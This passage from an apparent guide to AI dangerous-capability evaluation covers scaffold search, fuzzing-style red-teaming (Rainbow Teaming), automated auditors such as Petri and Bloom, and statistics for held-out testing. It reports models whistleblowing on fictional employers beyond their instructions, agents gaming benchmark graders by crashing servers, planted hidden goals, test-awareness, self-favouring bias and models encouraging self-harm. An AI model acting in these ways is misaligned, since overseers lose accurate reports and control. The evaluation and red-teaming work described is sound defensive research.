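*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) examined ADAS's practice of showing the designer every earlier agent. Across four sets of questions, agents designed this way averaged 52.2% on held-out tests, compared with 55.9% when the designer ignored earlier agents and 55.2% when it saw only the best seven. A full archive did help in *Meta-Harness*, but there the agent looked up the files it needed instead of receiving everything in one prompt. Lee, Nair and colleagues think looking up files this way became practical only with the coding agents of early 2026.

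El and colleagues also calculated how many questions a designed agent must answer before it becomes cheaper per correct answer than the best hand-written one. If the search costs D, the old agent has accuracy a₀ and costs c₀ per question, and the new one has accuracy a₁ and costs c₁, the break-even point is

n = D / (a₁c₀/a₀ − c₁).

Suppose a $300 search finds an agent that raises accuracy from 50% to 60%, and the old and new agents both cost 10 cents per question. The search pays for itself after 15,000 questions, when the new agent's cost per correct answer, including the search, equals the old agent's. If the new agent costs 12 cents or more per question, the search never pays for itself. In the experiments, the break-even point was about 15,000 questions for two of the four datasets. For the other two, the designed agents never made up for the cost of the search, partly because they cost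 more to run.

This calculation applies to a criminal who wants many cheap successes. Evaluators rarely run a scaffold 15,000 times, and most of them want to know whether a model can do something at all. For them, a search is worth its cost if it finds a success that simpler methods would not have found for the same money.

### Letting a model run the search

In the systems above, people wrote the rules and a language model supplied the changes. A model could also decide which experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models do this on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data. The model under test proposed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model read the results. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and the models were compared with the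 best human attempt.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as those best attempts (range 1.15 to 4.37), which roughly means it reached the same score with less than half the computing time. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months. An evaluator therefore has good reason to let a strong model propose the next configuration, at least when the results are easy to measure.

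The comparison was with people, so the result does not show that a model-run search beats random sampling. The tasks also had quick, reliable scores, which many dangerous-capability tests lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The strongest human participants began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and ignored later improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This weakness would matter more in an evaluation with only a handful of pass/fail runs per configuration. The evaluator can compensate by having the model propose configurations while a fixed algorithm, such as successive halving, decides how many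 runs each one gets and which to drop.

A search run by a model may also miss unusual ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 submissions from models and found no truly new component in any of them, though they found none in the experts' submissions either. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused to work on one of the eight tasks. Refusals are likely to be a bigger problem when the task is to improve an agent's attacks, so the evaluator may need a version of the model without misuse safeguards.

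*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Six leading models proposed 415 experiments based on seven research papers and ranked their own proposals. Their first choices matched the AI auditors' top choice more often than random picks would, but Kanke could not show that they did so more often than the experiments the models had written first. A model may propose experiments worth testing even if its ranking of them is of little use.

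### Baselines to run beside the search

Suppose an evolutionary search tests 60 scaffolds on 100 tasks, once each. At $10 a run, that is 6,000 runs and $60,000. These simpler uses of the same money show whether evolution contributed anything:

1. **Repeated attempts with the starting scaffold.** The budget buys 60 attempts at each task. If an evolved scaffold solves a task that the original failed 60 times, it has probably added something, since a 5% success rate would produce 60 straight failures only 5% of the time.
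2. **Majority voting.** This suits questions with short answers when nobody can tell which attempt is right. It helps only if the right answer is the commonest. With two possible answers, a vote of five raises 60% accuracy to 68% but lowers 40% to 32%. It is no use for exploits or laboratory protocols, because no two attempts will be the same.
3. **Independent random sampling.** The same language model writes 60 scaffolds from the same instructions, without seeing earlier ones. The evaluator then chooses among them in the same way as among the evolved ones.
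4. **Editing the best scaffold so far.** Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, keep only the highest-scoring program and ask for many independent edits to it. This beat repeated sampling on two of three mathematical problems, with no archive or islands. If scores are noisy, the evaluator should retest the leader before building on it, because a lucky score would otherwise block better scaffolds.

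All the methods need the same starting information, tools and total tokens, including tokens spent on writing scaffolds, and each should run more than once. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), the evolutionary method that looked worst on one task after a single run was the best when judged by its top result out of forty. A small pilot can therefore lead to choosing the wrong method for a large search.

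Running every baseline at full size would cost more than the search itself. Independent sampling is the most useful baseline to keep, because comparing the search with it shows directly whether learning from earlier scaffolds helps. It is also faster than the search, since all the scaffolds can run at once. In Gideoni and colleagues' mathematical tests, the simple methods took one to three hours per problem and ShinkaEvolve took about ten.

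## Searching for many different failures with fuzzing

An evolutionary search for the best scaffold can end with a single program, but an evaluator studying how a model misbehaves needs a varied collection of situations, because a developer who fixes only the worst failure will release a model that still has the others. Misbehavior is mainly a matter of propensity, so the evaluator uses the search to generate test situations and observes what the model does in them.

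### Coverage in software and in language models

Software testers collect varied failures with coverage-guided fuzzers, which work like this:

1. Start with a few valid inputs, such as small files for a program that opens images.
2. Pick one and change it at random, for instance by altering a few bytes.
3. Run the program on the changed input and record which parts of the code it reaches.
4. Keep the input if it reaches code that no earlier input reached. Otherwise discard it.
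5. Save any input that crashes the program, and return to step 2.

Suppose a program checks the first four bytes of a file one at a time and accepts the file only if all four are correct. Guessing all four at once takes about 4 billion (256^4) tries on average. A fuzzer that keeps each file that passes one more check needs about 256 tries per byte, or roughly 1,000 in total, if it changes the right byte each time.

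*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) describes AFL, a popular fuzzer that records the path each input takes through the program. Google's fuzzing service was then generating some 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 projects. Conversations with a language model cost far too much to test random changes on that scale, so evaluators usually have another language model write the changes.

Step 4 is harder to carry over. An ordinary program takes different branches for different inputs, but a language model does much the same arithmetic on every prompt, with different numbers. Some models send words to different sub-networks, though a new route through them need not mean a new kind of behaviour. Evaluators therefore have to choose a substitute for new code:

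- **A grid.** The evaluator lists types of risk and styles of request in advance, and counts a test as new if it fills an empty combination. The search can't find variety along a dimension that nobody listed.
- **Distance between texts.** A program turns each test into a vector and rejects tests too close to earlier ones. However, two very different texts can trigger the same failure.
- **Categories assigned by a judge.** A language model reads the response and names the kind of failure. This comes closest to what the evaluator wants to know, but the judge's mistakes then affect which tests survive.

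### Filling a grid with MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity search looks for the best solution of each kind. Its simplest form, MAP-Elites, keeps one solution in each cell of a grid. Here each solution is a test x, which has a score f(x) and belongs to the cell d(x). For every cell z, the search tries to find the test with the highest f(x) among those with d(x) = z.

Here is a made-up grid for an office agent. Each cell holds one scenario, scored by the share of 10 runs in which the agent misbehaved.

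| | Coding | Scheduling | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides a mistake | 30% | – | 10% |
| Exceeds its permissions | – | 20% | – |

The search picks the coding scenario in the top row and has a language model rewrite it for scheduling. The agent misbehaves in 40% of runs, so the new scenario fills the empty cell. The language model then rewrites the scheduling scenario for research. This version scores 20% and replaces the scenario already in the research cell, which scored 10%. A new coding scenario in which the agent hides a mistake also scores 20%, but the search discards it because its cell already holds a scenario that scores 30%.

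By this point, a search for the single highest score would be making small changes to the 40% scenario. MAP-Elites keeps the weaker scenarios, and any of them can become the parent of a good scenario in another cell. As in evolutionary search, the evaluator should occasionally retest the scenarios in the cells to remove any that scored well by luck.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used MAP-Elites to search for prompts that draw unsafe responses from a chatbot. Its grid had 10 risk categories and 10 styles of request. In each step, the search picked a parent prompt and a destination cell, favouring cells whose current prompts were weak. A language model rewrote the parent once to fit the cell's category and once to fit its style. The search dropped the new prompt if it was too similar to its parent. Otherwise, a judge compared the responses to the new prompt and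 the cell's current prompt several times, in both orders, and the cell kept the prompt that drew the more unsafe response.

After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the 100 prompts in the grid drew unsafe responses from two small Llama models, and 98% drew them from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Borrowing prompts from other cells helped, since two simpler versions did worse against Llama 2: one that ignored the prompts already in the grid, and one that never moved a prompt from one cell to another.

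The 92% doesn't show that there were 92 distinct failures. GPT-4 graded the responses for that figure and counted any unsafe response, even if it didn't match the cell's risk category. *RainbowPlus* (2025) also points out that a cell with room for only one prompt loses any variety within it.

### Writing tasks for the model under test

A search can also use the model's own mistakes to decide what to ask next. Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation*, start with an ordinary fixed test and give the results to an "evaluator agent", a language model that goes through these steps:

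1. It reads a sample of questions that the model got right and wrong, with the model's reasoning.
2. It writes down a hypothesis about the model's weaknesses and a new question to test it.
3. A judge checks that the question is valid and difficult. It rejects 40% to 70% of them, depending on the subject.
4. A program discards questions that are too close to the original test or to earlier new questions, which removes another 20% to 50%.
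5. The model answers, and the agent revises its hypothesis.

Brown and colleagues used this method on six subjects, from contract law to online harassment. In one case, an agent found that GPT-4o-mini had trouble with clauses that look alike but differ in wording. A set of 40 questions used about a million input tokens, so the method takes little compute.

The forecasting test doesn't require anyone to know what will happen. The evaluator asks a model for the probability of event A, of event B if A happens, and of both happening. The first two multiplied together should equal the third. Answers of 60%, 50% and 45% are inconsistent, because the last figure should be 30%. Models were about twice as inconsistent on the new questions as on the original ones, partly because the agent started with the 10 questions on which the forecasts were least consistent.

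The result also depended on which model wrote the questions. GPT-4o's inconsistency score was 0.33 on questions written by Llama 3.1 70B and 0.62 on questions written by DeepSeek-R1. The question writer, like a model that writes prompts, should therefore stay the same between rounds.

A search for questions that a model gets wrong will also collect faulty questions. Twenty people checked 20 of the new questions on common misconceptions. The majority agreed with the judge on every question, but individual checkers agreed with one another only 71% of the time. One published example is about the shape of a falling raindrop, and its answer options include both "like a hamburger bun" and "different shapes". Either answer is defensible, because small drops are round and larger ones are flattened like a bun.

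### Automated auditors

Anthropic's tool Petri, released in October 2025, uses simulated situations to test how an agent behaves over a long job, which multiple-choice questions can't show. The evaluator writes a short "seed" that describes what to investigate. An auditor model then talks to the model under test as if it were the user, and invents tools and their outputs. If a line of conversation isn't revealing anything, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try another. A judge model scores the finished transcripts on qualities such as deception and flattery, and people read the worst ones.

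In its first trial of Petri, on 14 models and 111 seeds, Anthropic saw several models try to report wrongdoing by the fictional company they worked for. It then changed one factor at a time and found that the models reported less when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, when the company's leaders were not involved, and when the wrongdoing was less serious, though some still tried to report a company for putting sugar in candy. These comparisons showed what makes models more likely to report, which a single transcript could not have shown.

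Researchers can measure how much auditors miss by planting problems in a model. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that searched a model for a hidden goal researchers had trained into it. The agent succeeded in 13% of attempts and often got stuck on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore prefer several independent auditors to one long investigation.

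The simulated environment can also reveal to the model that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added more realistic seeds and a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47% in the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested. But they also hid the opportunities to misbehave among more ordinary material, and some models overlooked them. A lower rate of misbehaviour after such a change may therefore only mean that the model missed these opportunities. Anthropic, which has handed Petri over to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, says the third version can run the model inside the scaffold it uses in real products.

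Petri is used to explore a model's behaviour, while its companion tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), measures one behaviour, starting from a description of it. One agent works out what the description means, a second writes scenarios, a third acts them out with the model, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The "elicitation rate" is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. On 40 transcripts, the best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores. Bloom also distinguished ordinary models from versions with a planted quirk in nine of ten cases. In the tenth, where the quirk was self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much.

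The elicitation rate depends on the testing agent as well as the model. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how much they favoured themselves when acting as neutral judges, at each of four levels of reasoning effort for the testing agent. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.38, where 1 means all rankings match and four random rankings would average 0.25. The agreement could easily be chance, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently showed the least bias.

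### Searching for very rare behaviour

If a model misbehaves once in a million responses to a prompt, a search that samples 1,000 responses will almost always give that prompt a score of zero. It will usually give the same score to a prompt that causes misbehaviour ten times as often. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, has a method for avoiding this problem.

Transluce trains "investigator agents", language models that write prompts likely to produce a chosen behaviour. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* describes an early version, which trains a model to work backwards from a response to a prompt that could have produced it, then uses reinforcement learning to make the behaviour more likely. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann (2025) explains how Transluce later added a second model that proposes bad responses, so the search no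 longer depends on the tested model producing one first.

The calculation gives a lower bound on how often the behaviour occurs. In a simplified version, p(y) is the probability that the tested model gives response y to the prompt, and q(y) is the probability that the proposal model writes it. If the proposal model writes only bad responses, then

log P(bad response) ≥ average of [log p(y) − log q(y)],

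where the average is over responses from the proposal model. Suppose there are two possible bad responses, each with a probability of one in a million. If the proposal model writes each of them half the time, the bound is two in a million, which is exact. If it knows only one of them, the bound is one in a million, which is too low but still true. When a new prompt makes both responses ten times likelier, the bound rises tenfold, and the search can follow it.

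Transluce used this method on open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. According to a summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the agents found models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. The method requires the probability that the tested model assigns to a given response, and companies often don't provide these probabilities for their commercial models.

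### Why found failures are hard to compare

The main objection to all these searches is that you can't use their results to tell how often a model fails in ordinary use, or which of two models is worse. Even when every model gets the same seeds, the absolute scores depend on what the seeds are about. Suppose 20 of Petri's 181 seeds give a model an opportunity to deceive the user, and it does so in half of them. Its deception rate is 10 out of 181, or 5.5%. Adding 20 similar seeds would raise the rate to 10% without any change in the model. Anthropic calls the mix of seeds largely arbitrary and advises using the scores only to compare models.

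Separate searches also give each model a different test. Suppose they find 60 failures in model A and 20 in model B. The obvious remedy is to replay every case on both models, using fresh runs, which might give these failure rates:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found on A | 80% | 30% |
| Cases found on B | 25% | 80% |

Over all 80 cases, A fails 66% of the time and B fails 43%. If the evaluator gives equal weight to the cases found on A and those found on B, the order reverses, with A failing 53% of the time and B 55%. Each model does badly on the cases found by searching for its own failures. A fairer comparison would use A's 25% failure rate on B's cases and B's 30% on A's, or test both models on cases found on a third.

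Replaying also separates failures that many models share from those specific to one. Brown and colleagues found that questions written against strong models were usually hard for weaker models too. The exception was o1-mini. Forecasting questions written against it were easier for other models than its general ability would suggest, perhaps because o1-mini was poor at forecasting.

### Estimating how common a failure is

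After finding a failure, the evaluator can vary the names, settings and other details of the case to see whether the failure persists. Gupta and colleagues did this with 10 scenarios, writing five versions of each. Scenarios that almost always or almost never produced the behaviour scored similarly in every version, while for those in between, a small change could determine whether the behaviour appeared. A failure that persists through most changes deserves more attention than one that depends on a particular phrase.

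This gives the failure rate within one kind of situation. To get the rate in actual use, the evaluator also has to know how common that situation is. If w is the share of conversations that belong to each kind of situation and p is the failure rate in it, then

overall rate = Σ wp.

If a situation makes up 1 in 10,000 conversations and the model fails in 20% of them, that situation accounts for one failure in every 50,000 conversations, or 200 a day for a service with 10 million daily conversations. Adding up these rates covers only the situations that the search found, so the true failure rate may be higher.

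The search provides p but not w. Schwettmann acknowledges that investigator agents leave this gap, and suggests measuring behaviour on real user data or building realistic simulated users. Transluce has since built simulated users for mental health, covering 14 behaviours and dozens of models in more than 50,000 simulated conversations. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that newer models were far less likely to encourage suicide openly, but that most would still help to write a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent.

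If the failure rate p is tiny, ordinary sampling takes too many runs. Pernice and Aranguri measure the failure rate on a series of blends between a model and a less safe version of it, then extrapolate to the original. This needs about 30 times fewer runs, but outside evaluators rarely have access to a less safe version.

### Turning failures into next year's fixed tests

Evaluators can add the best cases from fuzzing to a fixed suite and run them on every later model. They should first merge near-duplicates, rerun each case to remove failures that don't recur, and have a person check that each remaining response is a failure.

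Long conversations are hard to turn into fixed tests because the user's later messages respond to what the old model said. The evaluator can replay the old conversation up to the last turn, but the new model then has to continue from answers it might never have given. An auditor can instead rerun the conversation from the same seed, which is more natural but gives each model a slightly different test. Bloom can repeat identical prompts only in single-turn tests.

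Another way to make the tests uniform is to use a grid. SIM-VAIL, a framework for auditing mental-health conversations, combines five psychological vulnerabilities with six possible user aims. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* reports 810 conversations with nine chatbots, an average of three per chatbot in each of the 30 cells. A search could supply the situations for such a grid, as long as every model is then tested on all of them.

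A suite built from one model's failures will make its successor look safer by comparison. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 5% of all possible scenarios, but their failures are unrelated. If the suite contains only scenarios on which the old model always failed, the old model will fail all of them and the new one about 5%, although neither is safer. The evaluator can reduce this bias by collecting cases from many models and scoring each model only on cases found on the others.

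Developers may also train on the published cases, and a model that then passes them may have learned to handle only those. Samvelyan and colleagues checked for this by training a model on the prompts they had found and then searching again. The retrained model was also more resistant to the new search. Each year, an evaluator can rerun the old cases to see whether the fixes lasted and spend part of the budget on a new search for failures outside the suite.

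## Confirming the best configuration on fresh tests

A search ends with the configuration that scored highest, and that score usually overstates how good the configuration is. A configuration can come first because it is good or because it was lucky, and the more configurations an evaluator tries, the more luck inflates the top score. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

### How much luck adds

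Suppose that 50 configurations all have a true success rate of 40% and that each gets 100 independent runs. The standard error of each score is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or 4.9 points. The highest of 50 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so the best score will be about

40 + 2.25 × 4.9 = 51%.

The evaluator would report an 11-point improvement even though all the configurations are equally good. The table shows the average best score for other numbers of configurations.

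| Configurations tried | Best score, 100 runs each | Best score, 400 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 4 | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| 10 | 47.5% | 43.8% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 45.5% |
| 200 | 53.5% | 46.7% |
| 1,000 | 55.9% | 47.9% |

Inflation grows quickly at first and then slowly, and four times as many runs cut it in half.

Real configurations differ in quality, which reduces the inflation. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that covers this case. If the true rates have a standard deviation of s, each score has a standard error of e, and κ is the average highest value among that many standard normal draws (2.25 for 50), then the winner's score is too high by

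κe² / √(s² + e²).

If the true rates of 50 configurations average 40% with a standard deviation s of 5 points, the winner scores about 56% but has a true rate of about 48%. About 8 points of its lead over the average are real improvement, and the other 8 are luck. If s is 10 points, luck adds only about 5 points.

It is still sensible to choose the configuration with the highest score. *Valuing Winners* (2026) treats choosing the best option and estimating its value as separate problems, and only the estimate needs correcting. In the first example, any choice has a simple regret of zero, but the reported score is 11 points too high.

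Hu and Tang measured the inflation in searches where small Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored better. When every round used the same 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. They also tested GEPA, the prompt optimiser that reflects on failures, starting from a prompt that was already good. With 16 validation questions, validation scores on two classification tasks rose by 25 points, but held-out scores rose by 1.6 and 4.1 points. An evaluator with a strong hand-written scaffold and 16 tasks is in a similar position.

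Requiring stronger evidence before accepting each new version did not reliably improve the final accuracy. In a separate check, Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 fresh questions. This used a tenth of the resources of the search and removed the average error in the reported gain. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, so a check of that size can confirm a gain of 20 points but not one of 5.

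### Splitting the tasks

The remedy is to keep some tasks out of the search. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of government AI institutes, suggests 2 to 5 tasks for trying things by hand, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. It describes tuning on the data used for the final results as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. For an automated search, it helps to divide the tuning tasks again, into a search set and a development set:

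1. Put related tasks, such as two versions of one hacking puzzle, in the same set, so that the search doesn't see a near-copy of a held-out task.
2. Run the search on the search set.
3. Score a few finalists on the development set and choose the winner.
4. Freeze the winner, the grading and the analysis plan.
5. Run the winner and the baseline on the held-out set, and report both scores.

If the evaluator looks at the held-out result, changes the prompt and tries again, the held-out tasks become development tasks. The report should give the number of configurations tried, including the discarded ones, because how much the search score is inflated depends on that number.

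Related tasks can also widen the error bars. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the standard error on one reading benchmark was three times as large when the calculation accounted for questions that shared a passage. Ten variants of one puzzle should therefore count as far fewer than ten independent tasks.

To test evolved scaffolds, Wang and colleagues split Terminal-Bench into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing a scaffold and 34 for the final test. The evolved scaffold gained 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, gained nothing with GPT-5.4 and lost 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini, averaging zero. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of an average gain to overfitting. However, the average gain was only about 2 points even when they searched and tested on the same tasks, and 34 tasks with two runs each are too few to distinguish a 2-point gain from none. Gideoni and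 colleagues, whose scaffolds lost more than 10% of their accuracy on new problems, recommend at least 300 attempts in a final test, counting repeats.

### When only a few dozen tasks exist

Reserving 25% of 30 dangerous tasks leaves seven or eight for the final test. If a model succeeds 10% of the time on half the tasks and 70% on the rest, as in the earlier example, the standard error with eight tasks is at least 10.6 percentage points, however many times the evaluator repeats each task.

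The best solution is to search on harmless or easier tasks of the same kind and save all 30 for confirmation. METR (2024) similarly recommended that evaluators improve the agent on one suite and report results on another. But the best configuration for the substitute tasks may not be the best for the dangerous ones.

If no good substitutes exist, the evaluator can use cross-validation. The evaluator divides the tasks into three groups of ten, searches on two groups and tests the winner on the third, then repeats this until each group has served once as the test. This takes three searches, and the average score describes the search method rather than any one configuration. That average may be more useful for judging danger, since an attacker would run their own search.

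*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents SIREN, a method that freezes a shortlist of configurations, then takes the tasks that the search didn't use and repeatedly splits them in two. SIREN uses one half to set a weight for each configuration and the other half to score them, and averages the results over the splits. Each of these tasks can therefore help with both choosing and scoring.

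SIREN's default weights barely favour the top scorers, though. A configuration that scores 50% gets only 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 40%, so the result is close to the average of the whole shortlist. An evaluator interested in the best configuration should instead choose the top scorer in each split. This makes the confidence intervals somewhat too narrow when configurations are nearly tied. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, they contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for the default weights.

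The evaluator can also make a narrower claim that covers only the tasks already used. NIST distinguishes accuracy on a particular benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Rerunning the winning configuration many times on the same 30 tasks, without changing it, gives a fair estimate of its success rate on those tasks. That may be enough if each task is something the evaluator worries the model could do, but it doesn't show how the configuration would do on other tasks.

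### Proving an ability and reporting a rate

Evaluators need fresh data to estimate a success rate, but one verified success is enough to prove that the model can do a task. If one run in 6,000 produces a working exploit, the model can produce that exploit, no matter how many configurations the evaluator tried. If the same configuration then fails on every held-out task, the evaluator should report both results, because the later failures don't invalidate the success.

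Verification matters more after a long search because each extra run is another chance for a false success. A grader that wrongly passes one in 1,000 failed runs will pass about six in 6,000. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that on a CAISI benchmark of known software vulnerabilities, agents passed in at least 4.8% of the logs by crashing the server with a generic attack instead of exploiting the vulnerability.

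Someone should therefore read the prompt and transcript of each important success and, where possible, run the exploit against a clean copy of the target. If the search put half the solution in the prompt, the run shows only that the model can complete the task with that help.

### Comparing candidates on the same tasks

Finalists should attempt the same development tasks, and the winner and the baseline should attempt the same held-out tasks. As with bandit algorithms, sharing tasks reduces the variance of the difference between two configurations' average scores, because their results on those tasks covary. To calculate that variance, an evaluator can take the difference between the two configurations' scores on each task, then divide the variance of those differences by the number of tasks.

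Suppose that, of 100 held-out tasks, both configurations solve 35, the winner alone solves 15, the baseline alone solves 5 and neither solves the other 45. The winner leads by 50% to 40%. The per-task variances are 0.25 and 0.24, and the covariance is 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.15, so the standard error of the lead is √((0.25 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.15)/100), or 4.4 points. If the two had attempted separate sets of 100 tasks, the standard error would be 7.0 points. The lead is therefore 2.3 standard errors with shared tasks, which is fairly convincing, but only 1.4 with separate ones.

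Repeats help more when comparing models than when estimating one model's average. Testing the models on the same tasks cancels much of the variation between tasks, and most of what remains is randomness in the models' answers, which repeats reduce. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found this pattern across most of the benchmarks and model pairs it studied. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, the smallest statistically significant difference was about 11 points when each model had separate questions and one attempt at each. Using the same questions reduced it to 8 points, and also averaging many attempts reduced it to between 2 and 4. Many repeats are therefore a good way to separate the finalists when there are only 30 dangerous tasks, though they do little to show how the winner would perform on new tasks.

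### EvalAlloc

EvalAlloc, which Luo and colleagues released in October 2026, combines shared tasks, a low-cost search and a more careful final choice. They tested it on four benchmarks: HotpotQA, where questions require several documents; HoVer, which requires checking claims; DROP, which mixes reading with arithmetic; and IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Each had 300 search questions, 150 development questions for side checks, and about 300 test questions used only to score the chosen scaffolds. They ran two evolutionary systems, ShinkaEvolve and AdaEvolve, with 80 proposed scaffolds per run and three random seeds for each setting.

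EvalAlloc works like this:

1. Test the first 10 working scaffolds on all 300 search questions.
2. Pick the 54 questions whose results vary most between scaffolds, and fit a statistical model, similar to item response theory, that predicts missing results.
3. Test each later scaffold on those 54 questions and 6 others. Use the model to estimate its score on all 300, and give that estimate to the search.
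4. When the search ends, apply successive halving to all the scaffolds, using 30, 60, 120 and finally 300 questions and reusing earlier results.

The table shows average test scores over the four benchmarks. It also shows the number of evaluations used, as a percentage of the 24,000 needed to test 80 scaffolds on 300 questions. Scaffolds that fail to load count as zero evaluations.

| Evaluation during the search | ShinkaEvolve score | Cost | AdaEvolve score | Cost |
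|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 0.697 | 84% | 0.709 | 99% |
| EvalAlloc | 0.708 | 44% | 0.723 | 46% |
| 20% of questions, then the rest for promising scaffolds | 0.695 | 47% | 0.701 | 56% |
| A random half of the questions | 0.691 | 42% | 0.689 | 49% |
| None, with halving at the end | 0.678 | 22% | 0.640 | 23% |
| None, taking the last working scaffold | 0.504 | 0% | 0.591 | 0% |

EvalAlloc used about half as many evaluations as full testing and scored higher in all eight pairings of benchmark and system, but its leads were small compared with the variation between seeds. On HoVer, EvalAlloc's scores had a standard deviation of 8.5 points with ShinkaEvolve and 6.2 with AdaEvolve. Those spreads imply a standard error of roughly 1.5 to 2 points for each average lead, and the leads were only 1.1 and 1.4 points. The results are good evidence that EvalAlloc can match full testing with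 fewer evaluations, but weak evidence that it finds better scaffolds. With ShinkaEvolve, EvalAlloc still used 65% as many tokens as full testing, partly because better scaffolds tend to use more tokens per question.

Luo and colleagues then removed one part at a time, using ShinkaEvolve. Replacing the informative questions with random ones lowered the average score by 2.9 points, skipping the final halving by 1.7, and removing the statistical model by 1.2. The halving result is the most reliable because that comparison reused the same searches and the score fell on all four benchmarks. Without the statistical model, scores rose on two benchmarks and fell on two, so an evaluator could reasonably leave it out.

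Few dangerous-capability suites have 300 tasks to search on. Evaluators can still make the same budget split work with fewer tasks by searching on a small shared set and saving money to test the finalists on the rest.

### Signs that a search has fitted its own tests

Rerunning the winner on the search tasks and testing the baseline on both task sets shows why the winner's score fell on held-out tasks. Suppose the winner scored 60% in the search, 52% when rerun on the same tasks and 45% on held-out tasks, while the baseline scored 42% on the search tasks and 40% on the held-out tasks. Luck explains the 8-point drop between the search and the rerun. Of the remaining 7 points, about 2 are due to the held-out tasks being harder, judging by the baseline, and the other 5 suggest that the winner fits the search tasks too closely. With small task sets, each of these figures is uncertain by several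 points.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The score falls when the winner is rerun on the search tasks | Lucky runs | Discard the search score and give finalists more runs next time |
| The winner's lead over the baseline shrinks on held-out tasks | The configuration suits particular tasks | Report the held-out lead, and see whether an earlier, less specialised version does better on development tasks |
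| Search scores keep rising while development scores stay level | Too few tasks, reused too often | Stop, and return to the version that did best on development tasks |
| The prompt contains file names, hints or answers from search tasks | The search has copied solutions | Remove them and retest |
| The agent solves very hard tasks but fails easier ones | A guess, a leaked answer or a faulty grader | Read the transcripts and repair the task |
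| Held-out failures are of a different kind from those in the search | The search tasks are too narrow | Add tasks of the missing kind, search again and find new held-out tasks |

A low held-out score can also come from a broken test. METR's 2024 guidelines allow evaluators to fix "spurious" failures during the final test, such as a crashed tool, a truncated instruction or a refusal, because these provide little evidence of what the model can do. Failures of reasoning or knowledge must still count. The evaluator should decide in advance which failures qualify and make the same repairs for the baseline, since fixing only the winner's failures would inflate its lead again.

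## Stopping when more runs would change the answer little

An evaluator can keep paying for runs long after they have stopped affecting the result. Setting a stopping rule before testing begins avoids this waste. It also keeps the evaluator from ending the test at whatever moment the numbers look best. The right rule depends on what the evaluator wants to know:

| What the evaluator wants to know | Rule | When to stop |
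|---|---|---|
| How often does this configuration succeed? | Precision | The confidence interval is narrow enough |
| Is it worth paying to look for a better configuration? | Cost | The expected gain from another run is less than its price |
| Would a larger budget raise the score? | Plateau | The score no longer rises as the budget grows |

### Precision

If the runs are independent and the success rate is p, the number of runs needed for a 95% interval that extends e on either side is about

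n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e².

For an error of 5 points either way, this gives 385 runs at a success rate of 50% but only 73 at 5%. So the rule ends the test sooner for a weak model, where stopping early does the most harm. An interval of 5 points around 5% runs from 0% to 10%, so it can't distinguish a model that almost never succeeds from one that succeeds one time in ten. If the true rate is 1%, there is a 48% chance that 73 runs include no successes.

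One remedy is to set the allowed error as a fraction of the success rate. Measuring the rate to within half its value takes 16 runs if the rate is 50%, 292 if it is 5% and 1,522 if it is 1%. At $10 a run, 1,522 runs cost about $15,000.

The same problem arises with repeats of a single task. AISI's *Early Stopping*, part of the documentation for its testing software Inspect, suggests skipping the remaining repeats once a model has consistently passed or failed a task. This is safe after several verified passes if the evaluator only wants to know whether the model can do the task. But a model with a 5% success rate will usually fail five times in a row, so it isn't safe to skip the remaining repeats after five failures.

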